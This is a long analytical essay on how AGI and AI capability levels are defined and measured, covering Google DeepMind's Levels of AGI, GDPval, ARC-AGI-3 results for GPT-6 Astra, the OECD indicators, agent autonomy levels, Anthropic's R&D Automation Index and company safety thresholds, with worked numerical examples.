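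The new weights make the problem slightly worse. Memory storage now counts for 7% instead of 10%, less than auditory processing, although Reynolds presents it as an ability that others depend on. A system that was perfect at everything else but retained nothing would score 93% instead of 90%. Reynolds stresses that the numbers are only an example, but changing them wouldn't solve the problem, because keeping a system without memory storage from scoring above 50% would require giving that domain half of all the points.

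Reynolds's other proposal deals with the missing ability better. It adds three measures of stability, each scored from 0 to 1. One compares a system's profile before and after a disturbance, such as a delay, reworded questions or the loss of a tool. Another measures whether the system makes fewer errors over repeated attempts with feedback. The third measures how much newly taught material the system retains. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly right after a lesson, then 60%, 40% and 20% in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later. It has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, so its average retention is 0.5.

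Reynolds combines the three measures using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. If retention is close to zero, so is the result, however good the other two are.

Multiplying the ten domain scores in the same way would hide progress in other domains whenever one score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have zero for memory storage, so both would score zero overall, despite the large improvement between them. Adding the scores shows that improvement but hides the missing ability. The ten separate scores show both, which is a good reason to publish them whatever the headline figure is.

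Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once, giving the example of a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems and 30% on similar ones in a new session a day later. A model doesn't become worse at reasoning overnight unless its developer has changed it. The drop would be more likely if the first score depended on documents or tools that the new session lacks.

A more useful test for this, from Reynolds, is to run a system with all its tools, then with weakened tools, and then with none. In an invented example, one system's score for retrieving facts falls from 80% to 70% and then 65%, so the tools add to an ability it already has. Another system's score falls from 80% to 45% and then 20%, so most of it came from the tools. Reynolds would count only the performance that remains when the tools are taken away. That is reasonable for measuring the model, but too harsh for a product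 whose users always have the tools. An evaluator could report the system's level both with and without tools.

### Who sets the rules, and who can change them?

With this many choices, it matters who makes them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, audits several definitions of AGI to see whether independent evaluators could use them to settle if a system qualifies. The audit rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. These are the ratings for the two methods above:

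| Criterion | Levels of AGI | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can turn it into a test and agree on the outcome | partial | high |
| It requires breadth, in a form fixed beforehand | high | high |
| It states whether a system must be autonomous | high | partial |
| It specifies the standard or comparison group | partial | high |
| The rule keeps its meaning over time | partial | partial |

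Levels of AGI gets only a partial rating for its comparison group because it doesn't fully specify how percentiles relate to levels. It sets thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles but gives evaluators no rule for deciding who counts as skilled or how many tasks must reach the threshold. The examples above show that either decision can move a system by a level or more.

The high rating for the rival's comparison group seems generous. The definition names the well-educated adult, and psychologists have norms for many of the human tests behind it, but the 57% comes from graders' judgements, not a comparison with those norms. One person also chose the definitions, scored them and tried out the method. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that independent raters still need to test the method.

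The audit also covers who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it or appeal, and who may revise the rules. For Levels of AGI, the choice of tests, the certification of results and any revision all remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also makes Gemini, one of the systems in the table of levels. Aguilera Briones is concerned that a government or court that adopted the levels as a public standard would depend on a company with an interest in the result, but doesn't treat the company's role as evidence that it rated any system unfairly.

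Google DeepMind renamed Level 4 in 2025 without changing its threshold, so the revision didn't affect how systems are placed. But lowering the required share of tasks from 90% to 60% would move the system in the first example from Competent to Expert, even though its performance hadn't changed. Anyone who saw the ten percentiles before setting the share could therefore choose the system's level.

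An evaluator can prevent this by publishing the kinds of task, the comparison group and the required share before testing begins. Aguilera Briones adds that later changes should be recorded and apply only to later results. The independent checks that Burnell and colleagues recommend would also help, because someone other than the developer would verify the scores. The checks don't settle who may change the ten faculties or redefine the human sample, and so far the company also makes those decisions.

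## Which of the Levels of AGI have current systems reached?

Google DeepMind appears to have published no new placement of AI systems on the levels since September 2023, and nobody else seems to have made one from measured percentiles. The September 2025 revision by Morris and colleagues still lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved, but that judgement is about the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in 2026 describe invented systems, and a 2026 paper on uneven profiles compares two real models with people on only two tests.

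Placing a current system at a level therefore requires combining comparisons that researchers made for other reasons. The most useful comparisons cover professional work, persuasion, research and unfamiliar games.

### Professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. They include making social media posts, spreadsheets and slide decks from reference files, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The professionals who wrote the tasks also did them. Graders from the same occupation then compared each person's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and rated one better or both equal.

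In the first results, which Gizmodo reported, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models on 220 tasks. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. In updated results, several models score above 50%, and the best scores about 74%.

A 50% win rate against professionals' work suggests that a model has reached the Competent level, which begins at the median of skilled adults. This inference assumes that the professionals are a fair sample of skilled people, and that a model whose work beats half of theirs is about as good as the median professional.

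The professionals were probably better than the median person who can do the job, since Transformer reports that they had at least four years of experience and an average of 14. They also knew what their own tasks called for. Both facts make 50% harder to reach, so a model that reaches it may be somewhat above the median of skilled adults.

The published figures, however, are inflated by counting ties as wins. If 14 of the 74 percentage points are ties, the model won 60% of the comparisons and lost 26%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 67%. If 10 of Claude Opus 4.1's points are ties, the same method lowers its figure from 47.6% to 42.6%.

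An average over occupations can also hide where the model fails. A model that wins 90% of comparisons in 22 occupations and 10% in the other 22 has an overall win rate of 50%, but it reaches the median in only half of them. The 220 tasks include just five per occupation, too few to determine in which occupations a model reaches the median. If a model's true win rate were 40% in every occupation and each task gave one result, it would win at least three of the five tasks in about 14 of the 44 occupations by luck.

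Finally, graders compare individual pieces of work, so their results don't show a model's percentile among workers. A model that produced excellent accounts half the time and useless ones the other half would win about half of its comparisons, but an employer would not consider it an average accountant.

Even with a perfect sample, a win rate other than 50% can't be read directly as a percentile. If skill is normally distributed among professionals, and each person's work varies from task to task with the same spread, someone at the 90th percentile of skill beats a randomly chosen colleague only about 77% of the time, because the more skilled person doesn't always produce the better work. On these assumptions, a 74% win rate corresponds to about the 87th percentile. If nobody's work varied, it would correspond to the 74th. The variation matters much less near 50%, because it helps both sides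 equally.

So GDPval is fairly good evidence that the best models have reached the Competent level on this sort of work, and weak evidence about the Expert level. It covers only work that produces a digital product, and it doesn't directly test the metacognitive abilities that a general rating requires.

Newer models aren't necessarily better at GDPval tasks. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*) doesn't include GDPval results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, adapted the GDPval tasks for its own benchmark and found Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. This result doesn't show how either model compares with people.

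### Persuasion and research

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Debate champions are far above the median of people who can debate, so the result supports a rating of Expert or higher at this one task. It doesn't give an exact percentile, because beating the champions on average doesn't show how many of them the AI would beat.

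Agents did worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

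Two failures are weak evidence, because a system that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. Placing a system at a level would also require a human baseline, since the authors might have rejected a median researcher's attempt at the same questions too. The cases do suggest that a system can be strong at the engineering part of a job but weak at the judgement the rest requires.

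### What counts as the system?

A test of unfamiliar games shows how far a score can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons:

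| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Astra's score varies by 45 points depending on the amount of reasoning when these features are absent, but hardly changes when they are present.

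OpenAI had found the same effect before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six stages of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Yet OpenAI's launch page lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8% comes from the standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

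The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter score is better for rating the product people use. ARC Prize wants an identical, minimal setup for every company's model and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI says its settings better match real-world performance and don't specifically target this test. People remember their earlier moves while they play, so a model that loses its reasoning between requests has a handicap that they don't.

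The comparison with people is more informative than either percentage. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions for each stage among the players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of the stages, and 51.7% fewer per stage on average.

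A general sample is appropriate here because nobody has practised a game that is new to everyone. The median leaves out people who gave up or failed, so Astra did better than at least half of the successful players on nearly every stage. This result supports the Competent level at learning unfamiliar games, which is a metacognitive ability. It can't establish the Expert level, which would require reaching the 90th percentile of players.

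Astra's standing with the standard harness is less clear. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but a typical person may not solve all of them. Without a typical person's score, we can't tell whether Astra's 62.7% is above or below the median.

In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted guards' movements. The people in ARC Prize's sample had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

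### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI claims on its launch page that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. According to Spyglass, the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further at a press briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

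ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is much more open-ended. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of AGI. He doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist.

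Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objected to Huang's post. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. An incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Marcus's complaint about definitions is stronger, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what would count against it.

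Some of the disagreement is about which level should be called AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional AGI level, and the published evidence doesn't come close to showing that Astra has reached that level. Models had already met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's much lower standard in 2023.

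In 2022 Marcus proposed five tests of AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in any kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A system without a body can't cook, but it could still be Competent AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale. Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 an AGI score of 57%. Forrester complains that in the argument over Astra, Marcus instead used ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

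No published test of Astra covers close to the range of tasks that a general rating requires, so Forrester's own verdict, "barely competent", doesn't place it at Level 2, despite the similar wording.

### What an uneven profile does to a single level

An uneven profile is one in which a system is far above people on some tasks and below them on others. In their 2026 paper on the subject, Morris and colleagues measure it by expressing each result as a distance from the human average:

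z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

A z of 0 is average and a z of 1 is one standard deviation above average. They worked this out for two Gemini models on AIME 2025, the mathematics exam, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize test made up of visual puzzles. If human scores follow a normal distribution, each z also corresponds to a percentile:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average z |
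|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | z = 1.99 (98th percentile) | z = −1.02 (15th percentile) | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | z = 2.29 (99th percentile) | z = 0.47 (68th percentile) | 1.38 |

A general rating depends on a system's lowest performance across most tasks. If a system had to pass both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be Emerging because its visual reasoning is below the human median, even though its average corresponds to about the 69th percentile, which is in the Competent range. Gemini 3 Pro would be Competent. The main improvement is in visual reasoning, since both models were already far above average at mathematics.

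Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and the figures shouldn't be treated as more than an illustration. The mathematics comparison uses students who sat a selective exam, while the visual puzzle comparison uses a broader sample. The tests also have low ceilings. People average 64.2% on the visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so a perfect score is only 1.57 standard deviations above average, or about the 94th percentile. No system could therefore reach Exceptional on the puzzles by this method.

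Morris and colleagues measure unevenness as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. With two tasks, this is half the difference between the z-scores, and it falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model scores 0 whether it is equally good or equally bad at everything. The index therefore can't replace a level, but it measures unevenness, which a level leaves out. People are uneven too, so the method compares a model with human performance on each task instead of expecting equal raw scores.

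Different systems may have similar weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems and found broadly similar profiles. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. The estimates don't give a system's percentile among people, so they can't show which abilities are below the human median. If the pattern holds more widely, switching to another leading system wouldn't remove these weaknesses.

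A system with a low general level can still greatly affect particular jobs. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with a floor around Competent could replace workers in some sectors if its strengths matched what those jobs require. They expect very uneven systems to complement workers more often, because people would still be needed where the system is weak. They call for research to test this hypothesis.

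### Placements that the evidence permits

The evidence comes from different systems, and a placement has to apply to one of them. Astra's skill at unfamiliar games can't make up for what Claude Opus 4.8 failed to do in research, and the best GDPval result doesn't belong to every current model. With that reservation, this is what the evidence permits under the pass marks discussed earlier:

| Share of tasks a system must pass | General rating that the evidence permits | Why |
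|---|---|---|
| More than half | Competent, for the best systems | requires GDPval's assumptions to hold, and its tasks to resemble cognitive work in general |
| At least 90% | Emerging; Competent is possible but unproven | too few tasks have a comparison with skilled people |
| All | Emerging | no collection of tests covers every task |

The evidence doesn't support a rating of Expert AGI under any of these rules. A system would have to reach the 90th percentile on more than half of the tasks, and the evidence for performance that high is limited to narrow areas such as persuasion and competition mathematics. Even a high benchmark score doesn't show by itself which percentile a system has reached. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Without skilled people's scores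 on the same items, nobody can tell whether 41.4% is above or below the median worker.

If some abilities are compulsory, the rating may again depend on the harness. One such ability could be long-term memory storage, on which *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero. OpenAI says that in Codex, its programming tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills and search what came before. An evaluator who counts those notes as part of the system could teach it something new, then start a fresh session a week later and test whether the system can still recall it. If the evaluator counts only the model, they would clear the notes before the test and might then rate the same system Emerging.

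## What do the levels of other scales measure?

Other capability scales from companies and public bodies measure very different things. OpenAI's levels name kinds of system, from chatbots to whole organizations. The OECD's levels track progress toward full human ability in nine separate areas. Autonomy scales and Anthropic's index of research automation describe how much of the work people still do. On safety scales, a developer must add protections when its model reaches a given level.

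### From chatbots to organizations

OpenAI showed its employees a ladder of five levels on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to the news site PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced. Press accounts of Bloomberg's report describe some of the levels more fully:

| Level | Definition in the document | Description in press accounts |
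|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | converses with people |
| 2: Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3: Agents | systems that can take actions | acts on a user's behalf for several days |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | develops innovations |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | the same |

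OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and believed it was approaching Level 2. Its leaders also showed employees a GPT-4 research project that, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, displayed human-like reasoning. Quartz reports that executives drew up the levels and could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. In a July 23 post on X, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), the company called the levels "a work in progress".

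The main weakness is that the definitions include no tests, so an outsider can't reproduce a system's placement. The definitions are also vague. A system that books one restaurant table meets the document's wording for Level 3 because it has taken an action, but it wouldn't qualify if an agent has to work for several days. "Human-level" at Level 2 could mean as capable as an average adult or as someone with a doctorate.

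The five levels probably don't form a cumulative order, because each name refers to a different property. "Chatbot" describes how people use a system, "reasoner" how well it solves problems, and "agent" what it does with the answers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can aid in invention but can't hold a conversation, so it would pass Level 4 and fail Level 1.

The order is plausible as a plan for a single line of products in which each new system keeps the abilities of the last, since an agent that works alone for several days has to solve problems along the way. But on that reading, the scale is a forecast of what OpenAI will build next. It has no rule for placing a good agent that is a mediocre reasoner, which a rival might build.

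It is also unclear which level counts as AGI, as *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) points out. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly presented them as human-level AI. The objection has some merit, since no single person can do the work of a large company. However, a thousand copies of a system no better than a good employee might be able to run one if they coordinated well. Level 5 may therefore require more copies and better coordination rather than more capable copies. How hard it is to reach also depends on the organization, since a two-person bakery is much easier to run than an airline.

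### Nine scales from the OECD

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, published what it calls a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, after five years of work. The indicators consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Seven cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, the manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. The eighth covers knowledge, learning and memory, and the ninth covers metacognition and critical thinking. Experts assign the levels by judging the available evidence. The technical chapters were written by 32 experts and reviewed by another 25.

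The OECD's levels run from Level 1, which covers what AI systems mastered long ago, to Level 5, which covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. To reach a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the capability described at that level.

The language scale has six dimensions, each of which becomes more demanding as the level rises. The OECD lists them as the meaning a system can handle, whether it works with speech as well as text, the number of languages it covers, and its abilities to access knowledge, to reason about it and to learn. Suppose a system is at Level 4 for meaning, speech and text, and access to knowledge, at Level 5 for the number of languages, at Level 3 for reasoning and at Level 1 for learning. Its results at each level of the scale would then be:

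| Level | What the level stands for | Dimensions on which the system reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abilities that AI has had for a long time | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | first intermediate level | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | second intermediate level | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | third intermediate level | 4 of 6 |
| 5 | every aspect of human language ability | 1 of 6 |

If each dimension counts as one aspect, the system is at Level 4 when "most" means more than half and at Level 3 when it means five out of six. Either way, the overall level doesn't show how the system did on learning. A company that wanted a system to pick up its in-house terminology on the job couldn't tell from a rating of 4 that this one might not be suitable.

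The scale also uses two standards, what AI can already do at the bottom and what people can do at the top. The capabilities in between are ordered from easiest to hardest for AI. If developers solve a Level 4 problem before a Level 3 one, the levels will be out of order even though their descriptions haven't changed.

The main weakness for someone choosing a system is that the ratings describe the best of AI as a whole. They draw on language models, robots, social agents and older rule-based programs, each at the cutting edge of its own area. The language rating may come from a chatbot and the manipulation rating from a robot arm, and no system on sale has all nine ratings. The profile is more useful to a government that wants to know which human abilities some machine can already match.

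The ratings also cover only systems released up to the end of 2024, so they leave out GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD says it hopes to develop a systematic set of AI tests, modelled on the PISA exams it uses to compare 15-year-olds across countries. Rerunning such tests on each new model would be much faster than convening dozens of experts.

The OECD has since compared the ratings with job requirements. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes an AI Capability Gap Index that covers all nine areas. The levels are only ordinal, so a gap of one level might close in one year for one job and in twenty years for another.

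### The same agent at five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the role the user plays. To separate autonomy from capability, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request. At each level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT.

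| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | suggests searches, summarizes reports when asked, completes code | plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | drafts a plan and does its share of the reading and analysis | edit the plan, divide the work and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | plans and does the research, and asks for advice on what to explore | comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
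| 4 | Approver | chooses its own sources and data, and asks for passwords and approval | approve or reject the actions that need permission |
| 5 | Observer | produces the whole report alone | read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

A higher level of autonomy means less control for the user, so it isn't necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. A weak agent can also have high autonomy. One that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while a much more capable one stops to ask its user for advice.

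Even role names can cause confusion. In the autonomy table by Morris and colleagues, a "Consultant" is an AI that people ask for help, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the AI asks for help.

The developer chooses the level, but Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify it. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level, and the certifier would run its own private tests. The agent would need a new certificate if its tools or environment changed, because an agent that gains access to a database, for example, may need to ask for approval in new situations.

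For these tests, they suggest that an agent first attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a threshold, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help with which it reaches the threshold. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals, 85% with advice as well, and 95% when the user shares the work:

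| Required success rate | Autonomy level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 2 |

The same agent can therefore get four different levels, depending on the threshold, without any change to its design. The test also measures capability, which the definition was meant to keep separate from autonomy. If two agents have the same rules for asking for approval, the one that is better at the tasks may get a higher autonomy level. A certifier could avoid this by recording when each agent has to involve its user and what the user can stop or change, whether or not the agent succeeds.

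Users may also fail to play their intended role. If someone approves every request without reading it, a Level 4 agent is in practice close to Level 5. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A Level 2 certificate would give little protection in such a case. This matters for organizations that use the levels to decide how much oversight an agent needs, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* proposes.

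### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

An autonomy scale can also describe the work inside a company. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, wanted a more direct way to track how close AI is to doing AI research itself. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), they divide the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. (O*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.) They rate each task from 0 to 5:

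| Level | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | nothing |
| 1: Marginal | occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2: Assists | meaningful help with parts of the task; a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | large parts of the task under close direction; a person makes the decisions and combines the results |
| 4: Leads | most of the task, from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
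| 5: Autonomous | the whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. Anthropic adopted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at Level 3 or above, that none was at Level 5, and that the ratings draw on Slack messages and other internal records.

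Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The line between Levels 3 and 4 is particularly important because so much of the work is close to it. If 90% of the work belongs at these two levels and the rater wrongly puts a tenth of the Level 3 work at Level 4, a reported 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%.

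This kind of error can't easily explain the rise since February. If the same rater judged both months by the same standard, overrating would have raised the February figure too, unless very little work was at Level 3 then. A change in the rating model or in how employees write about their work is a more serious concern. To check, Anthropic could ask outside researchers to rate a sample of records from both months without telling them the month of each record. The raters would also need to interview staff, because Slack may not record the hours someone spent thinking before asking Claude to run an experiment.

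Even accurate ratings wouldn't measure capability alone. The share at Level 4 can rise because Claude improves, because employees trust it with more work, or because Anthropic builds better tools around it. The share could fall if the company required closer supervision after an accident, even if Claude hadn't changed.

The index also can't be converted directly into the speed of research. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other work, or lower, because supervision takes time. Epoch AI adds that some tasks may not need to be automated. For instance, people write memos to inform their colleagues, but AI systems may find other ways to share results.

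### Levels that trigger a duty

A wrong placement on a safety scale can lead to the wrong safeguards as well as a misleading description. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI assigns the levels itself, using tests and expert judgement.

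The order of these two levels is hardly in dispute. The difficulty is deciding whether a model has crossed the line. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cost 20 times as much as adding unnecessary safeguards to a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth adding when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/21, which is about 5%.

A developer following this rule would apply safeguards to a model that has a 90% chance of being safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) similarly treats the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but a precautionary High is weak evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. A difference between two models' safety levels may therefore reflect how cautious their developers are.

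Feng and colleagues point out another problem with such lines. Some companies treat an agent's ability to complete a task alone, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. An agent that needs a user to click "approve" stays below the line, even though it is about as risky as one that acts alone if users readily approve.

Anthropic's safety levels originally required stricter protections for more dangerous capabilities, but the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on public risk reports and plans for improving safety. Outsiders therefore need to know both whether a model has reached a threshold and what the company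 will do when it does.

One threshold in the policy is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

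These two findings can both be true because they use different comparisons. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.4 times the old one. AI then makes progress only 2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI accounts for 90% of the increase, the figure is 2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.82. Both figures ignore the help AI already gave in the earlier period. A threshold of "twice as fast" therefore needs a stated baseline. METR's range is also wide enough that Anthropic could be above or below such a threshold.

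Measuring how much AI helps individual employees doesn't show how much it speeds up overall progress either. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the help it had observed, which would mean a fortyfold increase if its staff were already four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Its author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If the fourfold figure were right, which the author doubts, Anthropic would be close to a doubling by this guess, though still far from one by its own estimate.

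Outsiders can't easily resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. An independent body with access to the full evidence could assign the level without publishing the details.

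A limit on a measured quantity would leave less to judgement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

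Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. So a company could keep a model's loss within the limit and still make the model much more capable through further reinforcement learning.

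## Do levels predict success on untested tasks?

Predictive validity is the hardest test for any capability ladder. Even if people agree on which items belong at each level and the order is sensible, a plain average of scores may predict results on new tasks as well as the levels do.

Probably the most thorough attempt to predict success on untested tasks from levels is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate what each of 16,108 items demands of a solver, then used the ratings to predict which items each of 15 models would get right. (This is a different team from the one that built the three-level medical benchmark.) The predictions are good for new items similar to those used to train the prediction program, and weaker but still useful for benchmarks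 left out of its training.

### What an item demands

A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability an item requires. ADeLe has 18 scales, each from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences.

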